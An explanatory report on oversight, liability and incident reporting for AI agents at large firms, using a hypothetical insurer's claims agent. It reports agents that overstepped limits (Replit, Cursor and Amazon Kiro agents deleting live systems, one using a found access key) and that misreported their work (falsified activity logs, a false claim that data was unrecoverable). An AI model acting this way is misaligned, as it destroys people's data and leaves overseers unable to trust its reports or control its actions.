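*Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports that the ICO takes the same position on personal data. On 30 October 2026, the CMA and the ICO issued a joint statement with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator, Ofcom. The four regulators, which work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), take the position that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the deploying company's responsibility. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026)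 explains that the statement concerns personal AI agents and how existing law applies to them.

A personal agent works for a consumer, for instance by looking for a cheaper insurance policy. The claims agent works for the insurer, so the CMA's guidance is more useful to the insurer than the joint statement. According to the DRCF (2026), the four regulators also wrote to ministers in November about what they expect from companies that bring personal agents to market. The same month, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial services, addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

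Singapore's IMDA wrote its framework specifically for agents. In it, IMDA asks companies to assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make particular people accountable for it, build in technical controls, and help users act responsibly.

Under Singapore's framework, companies start from the actions an agent can take and its autonomy, so the claims agent would receive close attention because it can move money without approval. The EU's list, by contrast, would cover a simple tool that only scores health insurance applicants but not the agent that pays claims. But Singapore's framework is voluntary, so the insurer could ignore it without a penalty. A court might still treat it as some evidence of what a careful company would have done.

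### Who pays when an agent causes a loss

Regulatory duties do not determine who compensates a victim. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls this question wide open, though it is less open when the victim is the deployer's own customer. If the claims agent wrongly refuses to pay for a windscreen, the driver can rely on the insurance policy, because the insurer's promise to pay valid claims still applies when it uses an agent.

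People who have no contract with the company usually have to prove negligence, which means showing that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their loss. A repairer whose bank details leaked might argue that a careful insurer would not have let the agent send files to unknown addresses. The law is developing slowly here because nobody yet knows what a court will regard as reasonable care for an agent. The victim may also struggle to get the logs that would show what happened.

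In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information that its website's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt. The chatbot told him that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after his flight, but the airline's rules did not allow this and it refused to pay. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but the airline's argument seems unlikely to succeed elsewhere.

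Under a California statute in effect since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove the rest of the case.

Liability for employees is stricter than negligence. An employer generally pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. This rule does not strictly apply to an AI agent, which is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong. Extending the rule to agents would matter when a fault was impossible to foresee. Suppose the insurer tested the claims agent thoroughly, and it still leaked a repairer's details because of a flaw that no reasonable test would have found. The insurer would have to pay under an employer-style rule but not under negligence.

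The supplier can sometimes be liable too. In 2024 an American federal court allowed a job applicant to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. The court accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, in the legal sense, if they had delegated part of their hiring decisions to it. It did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

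The EU's revised product liability rules make it easier to claim compensation from the companies that build AI systems. They treat software, including AI, as a product, and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses, for instance.

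These rules cover only certain losses, mainly death, injury, damage to personal property and the loss of personal data files. If an agent that controlled a building's heating caused a fire, an injured tenant could claim from the agent's maker. A driver underpaid by $200 for a windscreen could not claim, because the loss is purely financial. The insurer could not recover its overpayments either, because only individuals can claim.

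A deployer that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as the maker of the modified product, so it can fall under the same rules. Otherwise, claims against a deployer mostly depend on national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier for victims to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) concludes that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. The examples here also suggest this, because a customer or an injured person can often identify the deployer and claim from it but may not know which model it used.

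### How contracts move the loss

After paying a victim, the deployer may try to recover the money from its supplier. Whether it succeeds depends mostly on their contract. Software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to about a year's fees. Some also include an indemnity, the supplier's promise to cover particular losses, such as those from claims that the software infringes copyright.

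Suppose the insurer pays $600,000 a year for the claims agent, and the contract limits the software company's liability to that amount. If the agent makes small overpayments totaling $200,000 a day and nobody notices for 30 days, the insurer loses $6 million. It can recover at most $600,000 from the software company, so it bears at least 90% of the loss, even if the fault was in the model. The insurer has no contract with the model's developer. The software company would have to make its own claim against the developer, probably under another limit.

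A very large customer may be able to negotiate a higher limit or a broader indemnity. This would give its suppliers more reason to prevent faults, and smaller customers would benefit from any repairs to the model. But the same customer could use its bargaining power to push losses onto a small software company that couldn't pay them. In either case, the contract cannot take away the driver's claim against the insurer. Under the EU's product liability rules, a maker also cannot use a contract to avoid paying an injured person.

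### Whether any general law singles out large deployers

None of the general laws described here gives a deployer extra duties just for being large or using many agents. Where size matters, the laws usually reduce the burden on smaller companies. The EU's amendment extends several concessions for small and medium-sized businesses to companies with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million. These concessions include simpler technical documents and adjusted limits on fines, according to Orrick. Some American laws on frontier developers use a revenue threshold, but they do not cover companies that only deploy models.

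Larger companies also face larger maximum fines. Breaching a deployer's duties under the AI Act can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though for smaller businesses the limit is the lower of the two. A group with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore be fined up to €3 billion. This gives a large company more reason to comply, but it does not change the company's duties.

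The AI Act comes closest to singling out large companies in its rules on who supervises them. The amendment gives the EU's AI Office sole authority over AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The office can request information and carry out inspections. Because the rule depends on how many people use the platform, it would cover an agent built into a large social network but not one that settles claims inside an insurer of the same size.

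In Britain, the CMA considers it especially important to correct an agent quickly if it deals with large numbers of people. The number of people affected is a closer measure of what a large deployer's agents could do, but the CMA doesn't say how many people count as a large number. The AI Act, Colorado's new law and the CMA's guidance also don't require a private company to tell a regulator how many agents it runs.

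## How much can a large company see of its agents, and can it stop them?

A company that is legally responsible for its agents can control them only if it can see what they do. JPMorganChase's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes in detail how the American bank, a very large deployer, plans to monitor and control its agents. The bank sent it as a letter in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities that was consulting on good practice for AI.

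JPMorganChase sets out eight practices:

1. Attribution and traceability, so that the firm can tell an agent's actions from those of people or ordinary software and work out what led to them.
2. Containment, which limits the systems, data and other agents that an agent can reach.
3. Identity and "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access that its job requires.
4. Runtime enforcement, which allows or blocks an action before it takes effect.
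5. Escalation boundaries, which determine when an agent must stop or ask a person.
6. Testing of the whole workflow, both before the agent starts work and while it is running.
7. Circuit breakers and human override, which let the firm pause, restrict or stop an agent.
8. Named human accountability, so that an identifiable person answers for each agent.

JPMorganChase says it is still building this framework, and most of its letter concerns what firms "should consider". The letter is good evidence of what a well-funded bank thinks it needs, but weaker evidence of how its agents run today. The bank acknowledges that many of the practices are new and companies do not yet apply them uniformly. It also wants firms to match the controls to the risk. An agent that only summarises internal research needs fewer controls than one that reads customers' messages, sees their personal data and can act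 on it.

Several of these ideas appeared earlier in *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to learn who uses agents, where, how and why. Agents still struggled with some simple tasks at the time, and Chan and colleagues wanted more study of the measures before anyone adopted them, partly because of the risks to privacy.

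### One payment, from the inventory to the off switch

Suppose the claims agent pays a driver $380 for a cracked windscreen. The insurer's controls begin with its agent inventory, a record of every agent it runs. The claims agent's entry lists its owner (the head of car claims), purpose, model and permissions, so if the driver complains, staff can quickly find out who is responsible.

Keeping the inventory complete is difficult. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, quotes a software executive saying that an agent may exist for only a minute, so a quarterly review would miss it. The insurer could instead refuse log-in details to any agent without an entry. This rule would still miss employees' personal AI accounts.

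The claims agent logs in to the payment system under its own identity. If it used a claims handler's account, it would look in the records as if the handler had paid the driver. JPMorganChase notes that an agent can act in its own right, on behalf of a person or as a privileged part of a computer system, and that what it may do and who answers for it depend on which of these applies.

After the agent logs in, its permissions limit what it can do. It can read policies and claims and pay up to $5,000 to an account already on file, but it cannot change the account details. A separate agent that answers drivers' questions might be able to read the same claim but not pay it.

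The agent takes 20 actions on the claim, and the log records each one along with the data the agent used. The log also links the payment to the person who authorised it, in this case the head of car claims, who had approved automatic payments of up to $5,000. If the claims agent had asked a second agent to send the money, the log would show how the authority passed from one to the other. JPMorganChase recommends keeping records like these.

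*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to automatically keep detailed records of their work, which human employees do not do. But during the July 2026 test, some of OpenAI's agents falsified the records of their own activity. The insurer should therefore have the payment system write its own log and store it where the agent cannot change it.

Before paying a claim, the payment system checks that the policy was in force, the claim is unpaid, the amount is below the limit and the account is on file. These checks, known as runtime enforcement, run outside the model, so they still work if the agent has misunderstood its instructions, but they cannot establish whether the windscreen was really cracked.

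The $380 payment passes. If the bill had been twice the usual price for that car, the system could have held the payment and sent the case to a claims handler. JPMorganChase suggests basing these limits on how serious, sensitive and reversible an action is, and whether it affects people outside the firm. A firm might forbid some actions and require two people to approve others.

Agents can also ask for help. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Such questions are useful, but they cannot replace the insurer's own boundaries, because an agent that has misread a bill may have no sign that anything is wrong.

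That afternoon, the insurer discovers that the agent has been using last year's price list. A manager cuts off the agent's access to the payment system, and staff take over new claims. But the driver already has the $380, and stopping the agent does not recover the money.

### How much can people check?

Human review quickly takes up a lot of staff time. If each of the agent's 10,000 daily claims leads to one payment, checking every payment for one minute would take about 167 staff hours a day, or 21 people working eight hours each. Checking every action for half a minute would take ten times as long.

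Whether this is too much depends on how long the work would take without the agent. If a claims handler needs 20 minutes for each claim, 10,000 claims would take about 3,333 hours. Reviewing every payment would take 5% of the time the agent saves, and reviewing every action would take half. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the burden of oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent. In this example, the warning applies much more to reviewing actions than to reviewing payments.

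The one-minute checks are affordable but very dull. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who checks 480 a day will see a mistake about once every two days. People tend to stop looking carefully when a machine is nearly always right, a problem known as automation bias. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists automation bias and fatigue among the reasons oversight can fail even when someone is officially responsible for it.

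JPMorganChase suggests tracking how often reviewers approve, change or override an agent's decisions, which can reveal rubber-stamping. The insurer could also put known mistakes in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

Checking a random 1% of payments would take only 100 minutes a day. If 0.1% of payments are wrong, the agent makes about ten wrong payments a day, and the insurer would find the first after ten days on average. By then, about 100 wrong payments will have gone out. There is also a 5% chance that the insurer finds none for 30 days, by which time about 300 will have gone out.

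Random samples are much better at finding common mistakes. If the agent overpaid one claim in ten by $200, the same sample would contain about ten overpayments on the first day. If the reviewers compared each payment with the bill, the insurer could stop the overpayments after losing about $200,000, instead of the $6 million it would lose in 30 days.

Targeted checks can help catch rare mistakes. Suppose automatic rules flag 100 payments a day as unusual, perhaps because a bill has a new layout or a repairer's prices have jumped. Suppose too that these include half of all wrong payments. The table compares three ways to use the same 100 minutes.

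| Payments reviewed each day | Wrong payments found per day | Average wait to find a mistake that the rules do not flag |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 0.1 | 20 days |
| 100 flagged | 5 | Never found |
| 80 flagged and 20 others at random | About 4 | 100 days |

Targeting makes the reviewers 50 times as productive. If the insurer also holds flagged payments until someone has checked them, it prevents these losses instead of discovering them later. But the rules cover mistakes somebody has already thought of, so the insurer still needs a random sample to find the others. It could reduce the 100-day wait to about ten days by checking another 180 random payments a day, which would take three hours.

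None of these checks covers the claims that the agent refuses, so the insurer would need a separate sample of refusals. Even that sample might miss a bias. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that hires staff over a long period, whose worst effects might become apparent only when many companies' decisions are examined together.

A correct result can also hide a problem in how the agent reached it. The $380 payment would look fine to a reviewer even if the agent had opened three other customers' medical files along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise agents during the work. For the claims agent, most of that supervision would have to be automatic. JPMorganChase suggests monitoring important intermediate steps, for instance to check whether an agent opens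 more customer records than its task requires.

The bank still considers human approval important for irreversible or high-impact actions, but it accepts that human review has practical limits. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, reports that others in the industry see traditional controls coming under strain as agents enter core business processes.

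### Stopping an agent in time

If the claims agent works around the clock, it makes about seven payments a minute. A fault that made it pay $5,000 every time would cost up to $35,000 a minute, or about $4.2 million if the insurer took two hours to find someone with the authority to stop it.

An automatic circuit breaker could act much sooner. Suppose the average payment is $400, so the agent normally pays out about $167,000 an hour. If the insurer pauses it whenever payments exceed $300,000 in an hour, the same fault would trip the breaker after 60 payments, in under nine minutes. The breaker would not trip if the agent overpaid one claim in ten by $200, because this would raise the total by only 5%. The random sample would catch that fault on the first day, so the insurer has good reason to use both.

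The insurer also has to decide what happens to the claims after it stops the agent. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, recommends a rehearsed plan for who can use the switch, what triggers it, what replaces the AI, and who informs customers and the regulator. He does not consider a switch a real control until the bank has tested it in production.

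Replacing the claims agent would take more than 400 claims handlers. If the insurer had kept only 50, they could settle 1,200 claims a day, and the backlog would grow by 8,800 a day. A manager who expects this may hesitate to stop the agent over a suspected fault. The insurer would be more likely to act early if it had milder options, such as lowering the payment limit to $1,000 or sending one type of bill to staff. JPMorganChase also wants firms to be able to restrict or suspend an agent as well as halt it. It wants agents to be able to return to a known safe state or hand the work to a person where appropriate.

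Stopping one agent may leave others running. The claims agent might have started a second agent to obtain missing photographs, and that agent could keep writing to drivers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that shutting down a coordinating agent should also shut down the agents working under it. As a backup, time limits would end any agents left behind, and caps would limit how many could run at once. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that there was no method to determine when an agent had created another.

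Gardhouse and colleagues point out that even a complete shutdown cannot undo an irreversible action. The insurer could reduce this problem by holding payments above $2,000 for an hour, a delay most drivers would hardly notice. It could then cancel any payments still waiting when it discovered a fault.

### What companies do in practice

The best official figures on monitoring come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 105 firms completed the full version of the survey, and 80% of them had deployed agents. Nearly all (94%) had company-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. Similar proportions tested for leaks or periodically reviewed their systems.

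This gap is worrying, though most of the agents had limited freedom. About 46% of the firms had agents that could act within predefined rules, while 2% had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. At most 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as starting payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers. The claims agent would therefore be unusual in British finance, even with its $5,000 limit. The firms reported these figures themselves, and those willing to complete a long survey may not be typical.

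A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, seems to contradict this one. It found that 93% of financial firms with agents gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The two surveys probably define autonomy differently. For example, an agent that sorts emails without asking anyone has some autonomy, but not broad autonomy.

Australia's regulator of banks and insurers, APRA (2026), gives a less reassuring account of large firms. In late 2025 it examined a selection of large banks, insurers and pension providers, some of which were trialling or introducing AI for sorting insurance claims. It found that:

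- the firms had not yet adapted their systems for managing identities and access to AI agents;
- many relied on policies or after-the-fact detection, instead of technical restrictions, to control staff's use of unapproved AI;
- few monitored their models continuously, and firms relied on occasional or sample-based checks that suit changing AI systems poorly;
- many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI.

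APRA's findings deserve more weight than most survey results because a regulator with legal powers examined the firms directly. But they cover only a few firms in one country, and APRA does not report how many had each weakness. It expects every firm to keep an inventory of its AI tools and uses, but does not report how many already do.

Firms seem aware of the problem. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 organisations for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) and found that 52% of financial firms were piloting or using agents. About 60% of traditional financial institutions named loss of human oversight and "collective forgetting" as a leading risk, compared with 42% of regulators.

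Companies outside finance also tend to limit how much agents do without human intervention. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues of 306 people working on agents. It found that 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, whereas the claims agent takes 20.

Anthropic's study is based on usage records instead of survey answers. Among nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, 80% seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. A person seemed to be involved in 73%, and only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls, and Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the true level of human oversight is probably lower. But customers may have made later checks that Anthropic could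 not see.

These averages are a poor guide to an agent that handles money. The claims agent's 10,000 payments are 5% of its actions, so if payments count as irreversible, its share of irreversible actions is at least six times the average. People also had some part in a smaller share of tool calls on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%).

Anthropic found that people oversee Claude Code differently as they gain experience with it. New users let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions to watching and stepping in, and that regulators should not require approval of every action.

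Anthropic sells agents, so it would benefit from this policy. The argument is still reasonable for code, because a programmer can run a program to see whether it works, but a claims handler has no equally quick way to check a repair bill.

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed public information about 30 widely used agents. They found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them, but none for four others that could act autonomously, including business products from IBM and HubSpot. On some business platforms, a customer's only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. An insurer that ran its claims and pricing agents on such a platform would have to stop both to fix one.

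Twelve of the 30 agents either offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they reached a usage limit. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, so some may have undocumented controls. The insurer could also stop payments through its own payment system, whatever controls the agent's maker provides.

Surveys by companies that sell security products or consulting are weak evidence, since frightening results can help them sell. Stojan cites a research note that combines several such surveys. In it, 43% of organisations used shared accounts for agents, and 68% could not reliably tell agents' activity from people's in their logs. The note is labelled as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed. American Banker's headline figure of 72% also comes from a survey, and banks may disagree about what counts as a kill switch.

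A report by the IT company Infosys and HfS Research is more reassuring. Almost 60% of the 500 companies it covered used their most advanced agents only for simple, rules-based tasks, according to Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026).

### What a large customer can get from its suppliers

The insurer can see every payment request that reaches its own systems, but if the software company runs the agent on its own servers, the insurer may not see the steps between those requests. The developer may see only separate tool calls. Anthropic, for example, cannot reliably link these calls into a single task. The software company may be the only one that can put the whole sequence together, so the insurer needs its cooperation.

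JPMorganChase has the same problem. It warns that a firm using another company's agent may need information and technical features from the supplier to carry out the eight practices. It therefore asks policymakers to expect suppliers to maintain minimum controls and give customers adequate information. In a footnote, it notes that the FSB has already listed direct requirements for critical suppliers as one option for regulators.

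This could mean that even the largest American bank cannot get what it needs from AI companies, though JPMorganChase does not say so in the letter or mention any supplier refusing a request. The bank also has an interest in shifting some of the work to its suppliers, and it asks for flexible guidance for banks in the same letter. Still, a bank that could easily get what it needs through its contracts would have less reason to ask regulators for help.

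Even a very large company can be a small customer of an AI developer. A bank that spent $100 million a year with Anthropic would provide about 0.2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in mid-2026. The two customers that provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 would have had far more influence, but they may not have been deployers.

A customer can also threaten to switch suppliers, but only if it has an alternative. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and that nine explicitly let customers choose between suppliers' models. APRA found that few firms had tested a plan for replacing a critical AI supplier.

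Many financial firms know little about the AI they buy. 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) cites a Bank of England survey in which only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their suppliers' systems, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. Suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems the firms considered most important.

APRA found little evidence of contract terms on audits, model updates, incident reports or changes in how suppliers handle data. It does not say whether suppliers refused these terms or the firms never asked for them. If the firms never asked, better contracts could solve part of the problem without a new rule. The table shows what the insurer could realistically hope for.

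| What the insurer wants | Can a contract secure it? |
|---|---|
| Full logs of the agent's actions | Yes, if the product can record them |
| Notice before the model changes | Yes, if the software company gets the same promise from the developer |
| News of faults found at other customers | Partly, because the supplier may not know about them |
| The right to inspect the supplier | Sometimes, but the insurer needs staff who can assess what they find |
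| An explanation of why the model misread a bill | Not reliably, because the developer may not know |
| Full compensation for losses | Rarely, because most suppliers limit their liability |

Minimum requirements for suppliers would probably help smaller companies most, since they have the least power to negotiate. A developer that had to announce model changes could send the same notice to every customer at little extra cost. But financial firms, AI suppliers and regulators disagree about who should be responsible. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the financial institution, compared with 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI suppliers. Firms and suppliers most often preferred to decide case by case.

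The insurer could repeat its test every night on 500 old claims without waiting for its suppliers to agree. If an unannounced update raised the error rate from 0.1% to 2%, the test would show about ten mistakes the next morning instead of the usual one or none.

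## When an agent causes harm inside a company, who finds out?

If a nightly test shows that the claims agent has become less accurate, the insurer can switch it off the same morning. Other insurers that use the same agent remain at risk until somebody tells them. A regulator that relied on large deployers would need them to report incidents, in which an AI system causes harm, and ideally near misses, in which it could have caused harm but did not.

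Most AI laws put the main duty to report on developers and providers. The insurer has more immediate duties under laws on personal data and on computer failures at financial companies, which apply whether or not a company uses AI.

### Reports under the AI Act

The AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

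A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities, according to the European Commission's page on Article 26. Under the deadlines on the Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report within 15 days at most, ten if somebody has died, or two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so if an insurer waits ten days to tell its software supplier, the supplier may have only five days left to report.

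A deployer that can't reach the provider takes over the provider's duty to report. Under draft guidance from September 2025, the duty would pass to the deployer if the provider had not answered within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

The 2026 delay applies to only one of these two duties. The EU postponed Chapter III of the Act, which includes Article 26, to December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the postponement covers only Chapter III. So on paper, providers have had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2026, but their customers do not yet have to tell them about any.

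Article 73 probably has little effect for now, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rules for deciding which systems those are sit in the postponed chapter. Older agents could go unreported for longer, because systems already on the market by December 2027 are exempt, and while that exemption lasted, neither the insurer nor its supplier would have to report incidents under these articles.

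When the duties apply, the two companies may have to report to different regulators. A developer that makes both the agent and its underlying model generally reports to the EU's AI Office, while a separate company that uses the agent reports to a national authority.

Another duty is already in force for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in and also disclosed it publicly.

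These reports evidently left questions open. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission could put those questions to two developers fairly easily, but to find out how often agents leak customers' files, it would have to ask thousands of deployers.

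### American laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois also require reports from the developers of frontier models, not from the companies that use them. Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of an incident, according to Sidhu and colleagues, but sets a general deadline of 72 hours. The RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect in January 2027.

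California's definition is narrow. It covers injuries or deaths that result from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. That last case doesn't require anyone to be hurt, so the law covers some near misses, but only very unusual ones.

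An insurer's AI agent could leak every customer file without causing a critical safety incident. State data-breach laws would require the insurer to notify the people whose data leaked, but they don't require it to disclose which model the agent used.

### One leak under three laws

Suppose the insurer is in the EU, and its claims agent sends a file with 30,000 customers' records to a car repairer instead of the intended auditor. The records include bank details and descriptions of injuries. The insurer finds out at 9 a.m. on Monday.

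Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the insurer has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to customers is high, the insurer must also tell them without undue delay. Bank details and medical information in a stranger's inbox would probably pose a high risk, though this would be less clear if the repairer promptly confirmed that it had deleted the file unread.

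The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial companies, has an earlier deadline. The insurer must notify its financial supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An incident that affects a critical service is generally major if it crosses two of several thresholds. One is costs above €100,000, which the insurer would exceed by spending €4 per customer on letters and phone calls. Another is a loss of data that affects its ability to meet its regulatory duties. The leak would therefore probably count as major. If the insurer classified it that way at 1 p.m. on Monday, its first report would be due by 5 p.m.

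The AI Act would not require a report about the claims agent, because settling car insurance claims is not a high-risk use. If the agent that sets health insurance premiums leaked the same file after December 2027, the leak could count as a breach of fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives privacy violations as an example of an incident that a financial company may need to report under both the AI Act and DORA.

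Now suppose the insurer's email system blocks the message because the address is unfamiliar. The agent's mistake is the same, but most of the reports are never made.

| Law | If the email goes out | If the email system blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Notify the authority by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and customers without undue delay if their risk is high | No report |
| DORA | Notify the supervisor by 5 p.m. on Monday, then send an update within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the update | No compulsory report, though the insurer may report a significant cyber threat |
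| AI Act, claims agent | No report | No report |
| AI Act, health pricing agent after December 2027 | Immediately tell the provider, then the authorities; the provider reports within 15 days | No incident report, but possibly a warning about the risk |

The warning in the last row comes from the deployer's duty to suspend a high-risk system that seems dangerous even when used as instructed. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the authority. This duty could cover some near misses. But an insurer might reasonably conclude that a blocked email shows its safeguards are working, and keep using the system.

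In both versions, these laws do not require the insurer to tell the model's developer or other insurers about the claims agent's mistake. Another insurer might use the same agent with an email system that does not check addresses. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but no widely adopted system does so for AI.

The GDPR part of the table may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving companies 96 hours to report to the authority, and requiring a report only when the risk to people is high. White & Case noted in July 2026 that the wider package was still under negotiation.

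### How agent failures have become public

Few laws specifically require companies to report agent failures, so the public has learned about many of them from customers, journalists and security researchers.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Lemkin posted about all this publicly as it happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

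A similar case in April 2026 involved PocketOS, a small software company that used the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent found an access key in the code it was scanning, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the database and its backups. PocketOS's founder made the failure public.

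Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, but Anysphere made it. A regulator that relied on press reports could repeat the mistake and send its questions to the wrong company.

Amazon's case is closer to what a regulator of large deployers would face. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had interrupted a cloud service for 13 hours in December 2025. People familiar with the matter told the paper that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the system it was working on.

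Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to user error, specifically access controls that gave an engineer broader permissions than intended, and said the same could have happened with any developer tool. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one of Amazon's 39 regions. Amazon also said it had received no customer enquiries about the interruption, and denied the newspaper's report of a second incident affecting its cloud business.

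The two accounts of the December interruption can both be true. An agent can choose a destructive action, and a company can be at fault for giving it the permissions to carry that action out. But if a law covered only incidents "caused by AI", a company that classified such cases as user error would not have to report them. A reporting rule for deployers would work better if it covered any harmful action by an agent, whatever the company believed the cause to be.

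The failures at the two small companies became public because the people affected described them, while Amazon's became public two months later through a newspaper report. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but such a difference between small and large companies is plausible. A founder who has lost a database may need publicity to get a supplier's attention, whereas a large company can usually deal with the problem internally.

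Nobody knows how many failures stay private. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report by the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. Cawley (2026) reports on a survey in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*. If that headline finding applied to Britain's roughly 8,000 companies with at least 250 employees, more than 4,000 of them would have had such an incident. "Gone rogue" could mean almost anything, so the survey can't show how many cases are missing from Cyera's count. But the difference is so large that public collections probably contain only a small fraction of failures.

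Companies may also fail to notice or recognise their own incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Stojan reports that in a February 2026 survey by the security company Arkose Labs, only 26% of 300 business leaders were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. Arkose has an interest in this result, but a company that can't tell whether its agent caused an incident can hardly report it accurately.

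### What an investigator needs

A report that 30,000 records went to the wrong address does not explain why. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from industries such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. They look for causes in three places:

- the system, such as its training, its standing instructions or the code that connects the model to its tools;
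- the context, such as an ambiguous task, excessive access or a document with hidden instructions;
- the agent's errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting.

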